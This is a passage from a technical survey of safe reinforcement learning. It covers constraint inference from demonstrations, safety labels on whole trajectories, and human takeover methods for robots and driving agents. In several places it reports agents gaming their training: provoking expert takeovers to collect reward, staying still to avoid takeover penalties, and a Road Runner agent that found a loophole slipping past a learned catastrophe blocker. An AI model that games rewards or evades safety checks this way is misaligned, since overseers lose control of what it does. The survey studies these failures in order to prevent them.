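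None of these agents learned to be both safe and useful on the car tasks. On all four tasks, SafeQIL's average cost exceeded the budget of 25 that Ray and colleagues used. On three of them, the person earned more reward than SafeQIL and incurred no cost. SafeQIL's results also varied a lot between seeds, with a mean cost of 70 and a standard deviation of 73 on CarButton1.

SAC-GAIL, which infers no constraint, had a lower cost than ICRL with its original parameters on every task. This gives some support to the view that inferring a separate constraint is not always worthwhile. However, the whole comparison calls for caution because the researchers tuned every method for its balance of reward and cost, which they could not have done without knowing the cost.

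On PointGoal1, removing SafeQIL's safety-reward term raised the cost from 34 to 45. Removing training on the demonstrations lowered the cost to 8, but also lowered the reward to −3.7. Removing the bound lowered the average cost to 29 but raised its standard deviation from 2.7 to 14. Papadopoulos and Vouros take this as evidence that the bound makes learning more consistent, although three seeds are few for estimating a standard deviation.

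More demonstrations did not reliably help SafeQIL. With 320 trajectories instead of 40, its cost rose from 34 to 44 on PointGoal1 and from 57 to 77 on CarPush2. Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest that the demonstrator's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so similar states were paired with conflicting actions. With 160 trajectories on PointGoal1, however, the reward doubled to 11.3 while the cost stayed the same.

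### DIAL: constraints shared across tasks

Distribution-Informed Adaptive Learning (DIAL) learns an explicit constraint from demonstrations of several tasks. Yoo and Seo were concerned that experts accept different levels of risk, so a constraint copied from their behaviour may be too strict or too loose for a new task. They therefore let the designer adjust the constraint after it is learned.

The network outputs a beta distribution for ζ(τ) instead of a single value. Beta distributions lie between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. The method then takes the CVaR on the unsafe side, which is the mean of the lowest share α of the distribution (Yoo and Seo write λ for α). For a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1, the mean probability that the trajectory is safe is 0.90, and the mean of the lowest tenth is 0.70. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 therefore triples the learned cost of this trajectory,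 from 0.10 to 0.30.

This CVaR describes uncertainty about whether a trajectory is safe, whereas WCSAC limits the CVaR of an episode's total cost. DIAL's policy has to keep the average adjusted cost within a budget, so its worst tenth of episodes could still have very high costs.

DIAL trains in two stages. The first resembles the ICRL loop, except that each update draws α at random between 0 and 1 and the policy receives a bonus for visiting varied states. Variety is measured by the distance from each visited state to its neighbours, since wider spacing means broader coverage. In the second stage, the constraint network stays fixed and the policy learns a new task with a known reward. Yoo and Seo chose α by grid search, using 0.1 for PointGoal and 0.5 for the other three robot tasks.

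The experts were trained agents. Those for the robot tasks had learned with the true costs and without a particular goal. DIAL's second stage used the true costs only for evaluation. The table gives reward and cost, averaged over 20 episodes for each of five seeds, with the cost budget under each task's name. MECL is maximum-entropy ICRL and MERL is ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

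| Method | MountainCar (0.5) | CartPole (5) | BasicNav (10) | PointGoal (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERL | 74.2 / 4.26 | 695 / 99.4 | 215 / 98.7 | 13.3 / 34.3 |
| MECL | 36.2 / 0.64 | 694 / 86.1 | 210 / 74.7 | 7.1 / 27.5 |
| DIAL | 92.9 / 0.41 | 693 / 3.7 | 213 / 4.3 | 10.6 / 20.3 |

Only DIAL met every budget, and on three tasks it gave up little or no reward to do so. MERL's high costs do not show whether a penalty could replace a constraint, because MERL averages the rewards inferred from separate demonstrations and adds the result to the new task's reward. This can add goals from the demonstrations as well as safety. The argument for a penalty is about the reward that remains after the known reward is removed.

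In a driving simulator, the experts demonstrated left and right turns at a junction, and the agent then had to reach a new destination through more aggressive traffic. The trained agent reached it in about 80% of episodes and ran out of time in the rest because of congestion or collisions in the surrounding traffic. CoCoRL, a method that infers a safe set directly from the demonstrations, did slightly better than DIAL when there were few demonstrations but improved little with more.

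DIAL had to infer less in the driving task than it seems. The researchers had already defined the four events that matter (speeding, following too closely, colliding and leaving the road), so DIAL had to learn only how often the experts allowed each one. DIAL also does not prevent violations during learning, since Yoo and Seo observed unsafe interactions at the edge of the safe region midway through training on the new task.

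### Learning from bad examples

Safe demonstrations never directly show what is forbidden, but many organisations have records of failures, such as the black-box data from crashed vehicles mentioned in *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023). *SafeDICE* uses a small set of recordings labelled as bad and a large unlabelled set that mixes good and bad behaviour. It needs neither rewards nor a cost function, and because it requires no further interaction with the environment, training causes no new violations.

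The obvious approach is to imitate the unlabelled recordings while maximising the distance from the bad ones. That distance, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, has no upper limit, so training can chase it to infinity. SafeDICE subtracts the bad behaviour instead. Let *d* be the share of time, with later steps discounted, that a policy spends on each state-action pair. If a fraction *m* of the unlabelled data is bad, then

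$$d_{\text{unlabelled}} = (1-m)\,d_{\text{good}} + m\,d_{\text{bad}}.$$

Jang and colleagues estimate *m* as the smallest ratio of *d*_unlabelled to *d*_bad over all pairs. Suppose bad drivers cross the patch 80% of the time and go round it 20%, while drivers in the unlabelled recordings cross 20% of the time and go round 80%. The ratio is 0.25 for crossing and 4 for going round, so the estimate is 0.25. Subtracting a quarter of the bad distribution from the unlabelled one and rescaling leaves a distribution that always goes round. The new policy then clones the unlabelled recordings with a weight of zero on crossing and 1.25 on going round.

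The estimate is exact only if bad drivers do something that good drivers never do. If good drivers cross 5% of the time, the true fraction is 0.2 and the method removes slightly too much. The resulting error in the estimated good behaviour is 5 percentage points, within the proven limit of 5.9. Removing too much is cautious, but the estimate is a minimum, so it depends on a single ratio. If a network wrongly puts one ratio near zero, the method removes almost nothing and copies the bad driving along with the good.

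Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on Safety Gym and on a suite designed to reflect real-world difficulties. They report that it learned safer policies than the baselines without losing reward. However, SafeDICE is an imitation method, so it cannot learn a new task from a new reward.

### One label for a whole trajectory

A person who cannot drive a robot well may still recognise an unsafe trip, and judging a whole trip is quicker than labelling each of its thousand steps. The agent then has to work out which steps made the trip unsafe.

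The simplest method is to copy each trip's label to every step in it and train a classifier on the labelled steps. Suppose ten trips start at the doorway, and the person labels the four that cross the patch unsafe and the six that go round it safe. The doorway is then labelled unsafe in 40% of its appearances, the patch in 100% and the detour in none, so a 50% threshold flags only the patch. Early in training, however, the robot might cross the patch in eight trips out of ten. The doorway would then be labelled unsafe in 80% of its appearances, and the classifier would wrongly treat it as dangerous.

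Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), a method from 2024, turns trajectory-level feedback into a step-level classification problem with noisy labels. To save time, the evaluator gives feedback only on trajectories that are new to the agent.

Another answer is to give each step its own probability φ of being safe and require the product to match the label. For an unsafe trip with product *P*, the loss is −log(1 − *P*), and it pushes log φ down by the same amount at every step:

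$$\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

A safe trip pushes log φ up by 1 at every step. Suppose all values start at 0.8 and the agent makes one unsafe trip across the patch and one safe trip round it, both through the doorway. The unsafe trip has *P* = 0.64, so it pushes log φ down by 1.78 at both the doorway and the patch. The safe trip reduces the net downward push at the doorway to 0.78 but doesn't offset the push at the patch. Once the patch's value has fallen to 0.2, *P* is 0.16 if the doorway is still at 0.8, and the unsafe trip's downward push shrinks to 0.19. The safe trip's upward push is now larger, so the doorway's value rises. Comparing trips therefore identifies the patch as the unsafe part of the route, and this works even if most trips are unsafe.

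The method fails without trajectories that separate the possible causes of harm. For example, if every trajectory that crosses the wet paint also passes a particular lamp, the labels don't show which of the two is unsafe. Multiplying the scores for each step also fits poorly with harm that accumulates. If the person accepts 25 steps on wet paint but not 26, the last step is no worse than the others, so the model needs some record of the total. TraCeS, a method from 2025, also learns a separate score for each step from a single safe-or-unsafe label per trajectory, and is designed for cases where both the cost and the budget are unknown.

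### Whose attitude to risk

Suppose an expert always chooses route B from the earlier examples, which has a certain cost of 3, over route A, which has a 5% chance of a cost of 40 and a mean cost of 2. The expert may be risk-averse, but may also believe that the disaster happens more than 7.5% of the time, or consider it worse than a cost of 60. Any of these would explain the choice, but each implies different behaviour in other situations.

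Observing more choices narrows the range of possible α if the expert and the designer agree on how likely and how severe the harm is. The CVaR of route A is 2/α for any α of at least 0.05. An expert who prefers a certain cost of 15 to route A, but prefers route A to a certain cost of 25, acts as if α were between 0.08 and 0.13. Everyday driving rarely involves a choice between a risky route and a known, certain cost.

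Methods that match only the average return cannot detect an expert's attitude to risk. An expert who always earns 10 and an agent who earns 0 or 20 with equal probability have the same mean. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers a distribution of rewards and compares whole distributions of returns using stochastic dominance. One distribution dominates another if, for every threshold, it is at least as likely to exceed it. In this example, the agent's returns do not dominate the expert's because the agent exceeds a threshold of 5 only half the time, while the expert always does. Such a method can reproduce an expert's caution, but it cannot determine whether the caution was sensible.

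The expert is not always the person who bears the risk. A driver with a tight delivery schedule may leave smaller gaps than a pedestrian would like, and a person at a keyboard may drive a simulated robot more boldly than a real one. When a trained policy supplies the demonstrations, as in DIAL, the attitude to risk comes from whoever set the policy's costs and budget. DIAL then lets the designer adjust that attitude through α. Yoo and Seo advise a low α when experts drove close to the limits and a high one when they stayed well clear. Following this advice requires knowing roughly where the limits are.

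A single constraint learned from several experts may also fit none of them, for example if one keeps a gap of 10 metres and another keeps 30. Papadopoulos and Vouros mention a version of ICRL that treats the demonstrations as a mixture and infers a separate set of constraints for each group of experts, though somebody still has to choose which group the agent should follow.

### When the feedback is wrong

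People also make plain mistakes, and these do the most damage when the danger is rare. Suppose 5% of trips are unsafe and a reviewer mislabels 10% of all trips at random. The reviewer then calls

$$0.05\times0.9 + 0.95\times0.1 = 14\%$$

of trips unsafe, and about two thirds of those alarms are false. If the designer knows the error rate *e*, the correction is simple: subtract *e* and divide by 1 − 2*e*, which gives (0.14 − 0.1)/0.8 = 5%. This recovers the overall rate but does not identify the mislabelled trips.

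A tail measure is especially sensitive to errors in the feedback. If five of 100 harmless trips are wrongly recorded as disasters of 40 each, the trips look like route A, with a mean of 2 and a CVaR of 20. If a reviewer overlooks five real disasters, a dangerous route can look harmless, and a cautious α then offers no protection. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* addresses the problem of optimising a risk measure when some of the human feedback is corrupt.

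Collecting more labels makes a reviewer's random errors easier to correct, but not the consistent ones. If a reviewer always approves of driving too close to the car ahead, more labels only increase the agent's confidence that doing so is safe. An independent record of harm, such as collision data, can reveal this kind of error, which the labels cannot.

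## Human intervention during training

A person who watches the robot live can stop a bad action before the robot carries it out, whereas a reviewer who labels a recorded trip sees the harm only afterward. The person can intervene from the first step of training, before the agent has learned anything. Live supervision takes a lot of human attention, so much of the research tries to reduce the amount needed.

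### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a model-free agent could learn a task without a single catastrophe. They forbade one outcome in each of three Atari games. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, the bird must not die on the first level. A human overseer can prevent each of these outcomes just before it happens, and so does not need to play well.

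The experiment went as follows:

1. A person watches a slowed-down game and sees each action that the agent proposes.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person blocks it. The game receives a safe action instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward.
3. The system records every state and proposed action, with a label for whether the person blocked it.
4. A neural network called the blocker learns to predict these labels.
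5. The blocker replaces the person, and the game runs at normal speed.

Two of the researchers acted as overseers. The human phase lasted about four and a half hours, and the blocker then supervised for another 12 to 24 hours.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. Agents trained without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong blocker also worked on agents that used other learning algorithms, and even on an agent that Saunders and colleagues had previously trained to enter the forbidden zone.

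For comparison, they trained an agent that received the penalties but had no protection after the human phase. It caused far fewer catastrophes than an unsupervised agent but never stopped causing them, so a large penalty could not replace the blocker. In Pong, they traced the problem to forgetting. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, it no longer receives the penalty, and later updates can erase what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

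### The failure in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the blocker reduced deaths from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames. An earlier version did much worse because the agent learned to exploit a loophole in the game. A bird that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where the agent earns more points than on the harder second level. The early blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, in which the bird ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited for the coyote. The death rate then rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

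Saunders and colleagues think the blocker failed because this position looked different from the others. They spent 20 minutes correcting labels in its 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

As with other learned checks, training reinforces dangerous actions that earn high reward and that the blocker fails to stop. Testing the blocker on frames from the human phase can't measure this effect, because the agent later behaves differently.

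In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) trained blockers on 1,000 steps of human oversight. On a small island map, these blockers caught at least 96% of the dangerous actions in held-out data. A model-free agent with a blocker still entered the water 157 times during training, compared with 188 times without one. The number fell to 22 when a planner with a learned model of the environment explored first and supplied the agent's starting policy, so much of the improvement came from adding a model.

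### The cost in human hours

Saunders and colleagues estimate the oversight time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where *t*_human is the time a person needs for each observation, *N*_cat is the number of attempted catastrophes needed to train the blocker, and ρ is the number of observations per attempt. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives 4.4 hours.

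The agent supplied examples quickly because it was still bad at avoiding the zone. Once the agent learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If it had started with that skill, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must explore many rooms before it can encounter all the dangerous ledges. They suggest that an agent should seek out catastrophes early, under supervision, so that the blocker gets its examples sooner.

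The person also has to react in time. A car moving at 20 metres per second covers 16 metres in 0.8 seconds. Saunders and colleagues slowed down the games to give the person more time to react, which isn't possible on a real road.

### The takeover rule

Blocking corrects one action. In a takeover, the expert usually keeps control for several steps, which also shows the agent how to get out of trouble. If the agent proposes *a*ₙ and the expert would choose *a*ₕ, the robot executes

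$$\hat a = I(s,a_n)\,a_h + \big(1-I(s,a_n)\big)\,a_n,$$

where *I* is 1 if the expert intervenes and 0 otherwise. The resulting mixture of the agent's policy πₙ and the expert's policy πₕ is

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a|s) = \pi_n(a|s)\big(1-I(s,a)\big) + \pi_h(a|s)\,G(s),$$

where *G*(*s*) is the probability that the agent proposes an action the expert rejects.

Suppose the robot at the doorway drives forward with probability 0.6, turns left with probability 0.3 and turns right with probability 0.1. Whenever it chooses to drive forward, the expert takes over and turns left instead. The robot then turns left with probability 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. A shield that only removed the forward action would give 0.75 and 0.25, so a takeover also moves the data towards what the expert prefers.

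An agent can learn from a takeover that its own action was bad, that the expert's action was better, and that the state required intervention, so something earlier may have gone wrong.

Any of these conclusions can be wrong. People react late, so the agent may already be braking correctly by the time the expert takes over. The expert's correction may be clumsy. Experts may also take over in safe states because they are nervous, or fail to act in dangerous ones because they are distracted. The methods below use different conclusions, so different human errors affect them most.

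### EGPO: takeovers as a cost

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, trained a driving agent in MetaDrive under the supervision of another policy, *E*, which had learned to drive through PPO with a multiplier. *E* intervened whenever *E*(*a*ₙ|*s*) < η, meaning that it would be unlikely to take the agent's action.

Under this kind of supervision, the agent still collects reward while the expert drives, so it has an incentive to provoke the expert into taking over. When Peng and colleagues left out their safeguard against this, the agent learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road, and it never reached its destination when tested alone.

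The safeguard is a constraint on takeovers:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t I_t\Big] \le C.$$

This is a CMDP whose cost is 1 at each step the expert controls, so nobody has to write a separate cost function for harm. The algorithm adjusts the multiplier with the three-term update of Stooke and colleagues. In states where the expert took over, the critic's loss also lowers the values of the agent's actions and raises the values of the expert's.

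After 200,000 steps, or about 11 hours of driving, the agent reached its destination in 85% of test episodes without help, nearly matching the expert's 86%. It had 0.56 collisions per episode, compared with 1.26 for the expert. In a small trial on one map with a person as the expert, the agent reached a 90% success rate after 15,000 steps. SAC with a multiplier needed 185,000 steps for a similar result.

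#### A bound from the expert's error rate

Peng and colleagues also derive a limit on violations during training. They assume that in every state, the expert's probability of an unsafe action is at most ε. The expected discounted number of violations is then at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big(1+\frac{1}{\eta}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K_\eta\Big),$$

where *K*_η measures how many actions can pass the check. With a short list of actions, it is the largest number that pass in any state.

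If the expert's error rate ε is 0.0001 and the threshold η is 0.05, an action passes only if the expert would take it at least 5% of the time. A passed action can therefore cause harm at most 0.0001/0.05 = 0.2% of the time, because otherwise the expert would exceed its own error rate.

With γ = 0.99 and at most three actions passing, the theorem gives an upper bound of 3.2 discounted violations. The simple argument above gives 0.2, and the expert driving alone would cause at most 0.01. The theorem's bound is therefore loose, but it falls in proportion to the expert's error rate. In the experiments, better experts also reduced the training cost.

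The assumption is strong because it covers every state, including those the agent has already steered the car into. If the car is moving too fast to stop before a wall, every action is unsafe and the expert's error rate in that state is 1. The expert can meet the assumption only by taking over before a crash becomes unavoidable.

The formula also treats *E*(*a*|*s*) as a probability, which works for discrete actions but not for continuous steering. If the expert's probability density is high enough in a narrow band of unsafe angles, those angles pass the check even if the expert steers into the band only once in 10,000 steps. An agent that settled on that band could fail at almost every step. For continuous actions, the bound therefore needs a limit on how narrowly the agent can concentrate its choices.

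### HACO: learning without a reward

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) replaced the supervising policy with a person at a steering wheel. Their method, Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), receives neither the simulator's reward nor its cost. The person presses a paddle to take over, either to prevent accidents or to correct unhelpful behaviour.

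The critic learns a proxy value, which ranks actions by what the person seems to prefer. It reduces

$$\big(y-Q(s,\hat a)\big)^2 + I(s,a_n)\big(Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\big).$$

The second term lowers the value of the overridden action and raises the value of the person's action. The first term carries the person's preferences back to earlier states. In it, *y* is the discounted value of the next state plus SAC's entropy bonus, without any reward.

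A separate critic estimates future takeover costs, which the policy tries to keep low. HACO charges a cost only at the start of a takeover:

$$C(s,a_n) = 1-\frac{a_n\cdot a_h}{\|a_n\|\,\|a_h\|}.$$

Suppose the person brakes while steering straight. If the agent was accelerating in a straight line, the two actions point in opposite directions and the cost is 2. If the agent had already begun to brake, the cost is 0, so a late takeover does not penalize an agent that reacted correctly. But the formula ignores the size of an action, so an agent that brakes far too gently also has a cost of 0.

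When Li and colleagues instead gave every takeover a constant cost of 1, the agent learned to stay at its starting point. When they removed the cost, it drove towards the edge of the road so that the person would take over. Li and colleagues ran each test only once, but neither agent ever reached its destination alone.

In the main experiment, one person supervised each run for about 50 minutes. The person drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, or 28%, but had to watch all of them. There were about 30 violations during training, and the final agent reached its destination in 83% of test episodes. These results are averages over three runs. With fewer but longer takeovers, the success rate was only 40%. HACO also learned to drive slowly and yield often, because people usually slow down to escape danger.

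Li and colleagues prove that human supervision limits risk during training. Any such limit depends on two kinds of human error, choosing a bad correction and failing to take over.

### PVP: labels that spread

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, simplify this approach. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) labels the person's action +1 and the overridden action −1. At each takeover step, the critic reduces

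$$\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2.$$

It also learns from all executed actions with the reward-free target γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), which spreads the labels to steps without a takeover. Suppose the agent drives up to the doorway unaided and proposes going forward, but the person turns left. The value of turning left moves towards +1, and the value of going forward moves towards −1. With γ = 0.9, the step that led to the doorway has a target of 0.9, and the step before it has a target of 0.81.

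Giving the person's action a reward of +1 and the agent's overridden action a reward of −1 does not work. The robot never executes the overridden action, so nobody knows which state would have followed, and the critic cannot form a target for that action. Only the +1 remains, which the agent can collect by provoking takeovers. In a preliminary test, an agent trained this way learned nothing useful.

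PVP has a related weakness, because its labels do not mark the state as undesirable. Suppose the robot turns too sharply and the person reacts only once it is skidding. The correction receives +1, so the target for the sharp turn that caused the skid can be as high as 0.9. To prevent this, the person has to override the sharp turn itself. Peng and colleagues also assume that the person always demonstrates desirable actions, and they acknowledge that poor demonstrations harm learning.

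PVP stores the person's steps and the agent's steps in separate buffers and draws half of every batch from each. Otherwise, brief but important corrections would become a tiny share of the data as the agent improves. PVP also uses a policy without random variation, because people found it tiring to supervise a car that kept twitching. In CARLA, adding randomness reduced the success rate from 73% to 20% and almost doubled the number of steps a person had to drive.

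In CARLA, the PVP agent learned within 30 minutes, and a person drove for 6,600 of its 24,000 steps. In MetaDrive, a person using a keyboard drove for 14,600 of 40,000 steps, and the agent reached its destination in 86% of test episodes. HACO reached its destination in 14% of episodes in the same test, compared with 83% in its own paper. Peng and colleagues report the best saved version of each agent, so the results may look slightly better than an ordinary user could expect.

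The MetaDrive training had about 77 crashes, or 1.9 per 1,000 steps, far fewer than unsupervised training. But the person who recorded the study's demonstrations also crashed 39 times in 30,000 steps while driving alone, or 1.3 times per 1,000 steps, so even an agent that obeyed this expert perfectly would have crashed fairly often.

### RLIF: a penalty for needing help

RLIF (Luo et al., 2023) relies mainly on the fact that the expert had to step in. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), RLIF turns the start of each intervention into a negative reward and then applies off-policy reinforcement learning. Unlike methods that imitate the expert's corrections, it therefore does not need those corrections to be nearly optimal.

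Suppose the penalty is −1 and γ is 0.9. If a sharp turn reliably leads to a takeover three steps later, the turn's value approaches −0.9³ = −0.73. The agent learns to avoid the turn even though the person reacted late, whereas PVP could give the turn a high value.

This advantage depends on when people intervene. If someone takes over only for dangerous driving, a robot can avoid every penalty by never moving, much as HACO did with a constant cost. The expert must therefore also take over when the robot wastes time, or the designer must supply a task reward. An expert who takes over too early teaches the agent to avoid safe states, even if the correction that follows is good.

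### Training on real robots

Methods for real robots have to learn from few interventions. HIL-SERL, one such human-in-the-loop method, stores the transitions from takeovers in both the demonstration buffer and the ordinary replay buffer.

If the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 transitions and the ordinary buffer holds 50,000, and each supplies half of every batch, the agent samples each human correction 25 times as often as a transition from its own driving. This makes good use of scarce human time, but the agent also replays bad corrections just as often.

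Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, adapted PVP for two real robots, a four-wheeled delivery robot and Unitree's four-legged Go2. Their version, PVP4Real, adds an imitation term that makes the policy more likely to choose the person's actions. The robots learned from scratch, without a reward or a simulator.

An operator with a joystick supervised 2,000 steps in each task, which took about 7 minutes. Each experiment took less than 15 minutes including delays. The delivery robot learned to travel along a corridor using colour and depth images, while avoiding obstacles and people. Both robots also learned to follow a person, using a detector that marked the person's position in the camera image. The table compares PVP4Real with behaviour cloning from about 2,000 steps of human driving. Each row covers 20 trials.

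| Robot and test | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot, empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Delivery robot, fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Delivery robot, walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Delivery robot, emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Delivery robot, following straight ahead | 100% | 100% |
| Delivery robot, following a left curve | 60% | 80% |
| Delivery robot, following a right curve | 60% | 100% |
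| Delivery robot, sudden stop | 45% | 85% |
| Go2, following straight ahead | 80% | 100% |
| Go2, following a left curve | 60% | 100% |
| Go2, following a right curve | 100% | 100% |
| Go2, sharp turn | 0% | 100% |
| Go2, sudden stop | 80% | 100% |

PVP4Real did much better than cloning on most of the tests and needed no more human data. Peng and colleagues explain that the cloned policy often got stuck in unfamiliar situations, such as facing a wall, while the operator could correct the robot training with PVP4Real whenever this happened.

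These results are stronger evidence of fast learning than of safety. A robot that fails about one time in ten could still succeed 20 times in a row, and the robot failed in three of its 20 trials with fixed obstacles. The table covers only the finished policies, not any collisions that happened while the operator was supervising. The robots made only five decisions per second, and following took place in an empty car park, so the operator had more time to react than on a busy road.

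### Predicting where help will be needed

In all these methods, a person must watch continuously and guess what the agent will do next. ThriftyDAgger, an interactive imitation method, instead requests help based on estimates of novelty and risk. This requires less of the person's attention, but the method won't request help in a dangerous situation if both estimates are low.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, keep the person in charge and show them a forecast. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL) works as follows in MetaDrive:

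1. The agent proposes an action, and a predictor calculates where the car would be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it kept repeating that action.
2. The screen shows the predicted path as a line of dots. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes over for those ten steps.
3. The algorithm records that the person's action was better than the agent's, both in the current state and in the first four predicted states.
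4. The policy learns to imitate the person's actions and to prefer them to its own in all the recorded states.

For a recorded state *s* with the person's action *a*⁺ and the agent's action *a*⁻, the preference part of the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^+|s)}{\pi(a^-|s)}\Big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, sets how sharply the loss responds. If the policy gives the person's action a probability of 0.2 and its own 0.6, the loss is 0.75. Swapping the probabilities reduces it to 0.64.

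One takeover teaches the agent about dangerous states that the car never entered, but the method assumes that the person would make the same correction in each of those states. A left turn may avoid a parked car now but hit the kerb half a second later. Cai and colleagues found that the success rate rose as they extended the labels from two predicted states to four, then fell beyond four. Their theorem reflects this trade-off, but it bounds the difference in performance between the agent and the expert, not the number of violations.

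With real people supervising, PPL reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes. A person drove for 2,900 of those steps. PVP reached 46% after the same number of steps, with a person driving for 4,900 of them. The people themselves succeeded 95% of the time.

PPL needs a predictor of future states, so it is not strictly model-free. Cai and colleagues first used the simulator as the predictor. When they replaced it with a simple formula for the car's motion that treated all other traffic as stationary, the success rate with a trained expert fell only from 81% to 78%. However, that formula could fail to predict a pedestrian stepping into the road. Cai and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

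*UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over for safety. Because the intervention agent learns alongside the main policy, it starts with little experience of where help is needed, so the person is most important early in training.

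## Combining risk estimates with expert intervention

A person who supervises a learning robot has to stay alert for hours and recognise danger early enough to act. An agent that estimates its own risk can take over some of this work. It can use the estimate to decide when to ask for help, which action to execute, how to interpret an ill-timed takeover and which experience to replay. Most of the agents described here still train their policies on mean returns, so the risk estimate affects only part of their behaviour.

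### When to ask for help

In ThriftyDAgger, an imitation method that Hoque and colleagues introduced in 2021, the robot asks for help when its estimate of either novelty or risk is too high. The novelty test trains several copies of the policy, each on a different sample of the expert's data, and measures how much their proposed actions vary. Three copies might propose steering angles of 9°, 10° and 11° at the doorway, with a variance of 0.67, but −20°, 10° and 40° in an unfamiliar corridor, with a variance of 600. For the risk test, a critic estimates the probability of completing the task, and the risk is one minus that probability. This test can trigger a request for help at a familiar but narrow gap where the robot often fails, even though the copies agree there.

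The designer specifies how often the expert is available, and ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds to match. The method defines risk as failing the task, so a robot getting stuck counts the same as a robot falling down the stairs.

#### Advice based on a distributional critic

Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Their agent controls a car's acceleration at junctions without traffic lights in CARLA. It has several implicit quantile networks that share an encoder and train on different parts of the replay buffer. At each step it does the following:

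1. Each network estimates the CVaR of the return for every action.
2. The agent selects the action with the highest average CVaR.
3. It measures its ignorance by the variance of the CVaR estimates across networks, averaged over all actions.
4. It measures the randomness of the selected action by the variance of that action's lower-tail quantiles.
5. If either measure exceeds a set percentile of its own recent values, the agent asks the expert for an action.

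Step 4 can miss severe risks because it measures only how much the bad outcomes vary. Route A from the earlier examples has a cost of 40 in 5% of crossings and zero otherwise. Half of the worst 10% of crossings have a cost of 40 and half have a cost of 0, so their variance is 400. The worst 5% all have a cost of 40, so at α = 0.05 the variance is zero and step 4 gives no warning. An action certain to cause a crash also has zero variance. Step 3 may still trigger a request in these cases, but only if the networks disagree.

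The percentile in step 5 sets a threshold without requiring anyone to know in advance how large the estimates will be. The threshold is also relative, so at the 90th percentile, if the estimates are stable, each measure triggers a request in about 10% of steps, whether the agent is a beginner that needs help almost everywhere or is almost fully trained and needs none.

Once the expert takes over, it drives for a set number of steps, and then the agent must drive alone for a set number. With one step of each, the agent reached its destination in 67.3% of tests in fairly dense traffic, compared with 67.0% for an agent without an expert. With five steps of each, it succeeded in 73.5%. In the densest traffic, five-step advice raised success from 55.3% to 60.7%. Each gain is about as large as the standard deviation of the results without an expert, which came from three training seeds with three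 evaluations each.

In the results above, the expert could advise during half of training. When Abouelazm and colleagues raised this to 75%, success fell to 64.2% and 47.1%, worse than with no expert. An optional rule that returns control to the agent early, once its own action probably has a better CVaR than the expert's, raised these figures to 72.1% and 59.3%.

The expert was CARLA's rule-based traffic controller, which has access to the positions of vehicles that the agent's sensors may miss but does not necessarily drive well. The reported measures come from tests of finished policies on unseen junctions, so they do not show whether the advice prevented collisions during training. After training, making the car brake to a stop whenever the estimate in step 4 was unusually high raised success in the fairly dense traffic to 76%, without any expert.

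#### UniIntervene++: a learned supervisor

In *UniIntervene++*, most of the help comes from software. A Q-learning scheduler chooses whether to leave control of a robot arm with the learning policy, steer the gripper back towards a successful demonstration, or run a task-specific program that plans movements and grasps from the estimated positions of objects.

The scheduler estimates the total reward from each option, minus a penalty for using assistance and for taking a long time. Suppose the expected reward is 0.6 under the learning policy and 0.7 under the program, and the penalty for using the program is 0.2. The program's net value is 0.5, so the learning policy keeps control. Because the scheduler compares expected rewards, a 2% chance that the policy will break something barely changes its value unless the task reward includes a large penalty for breakage.

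A scheduler that always chose the reliable program would never get evidence that the policy had improved, just as a robot that stops trying an action can't correct a false alarm about it. UniIntervene++ therefore sets aside periods when the policy must act without automated help. These periods grow longer when the policy makes good progress along the demonstrated path and shorter when it strays from that path.

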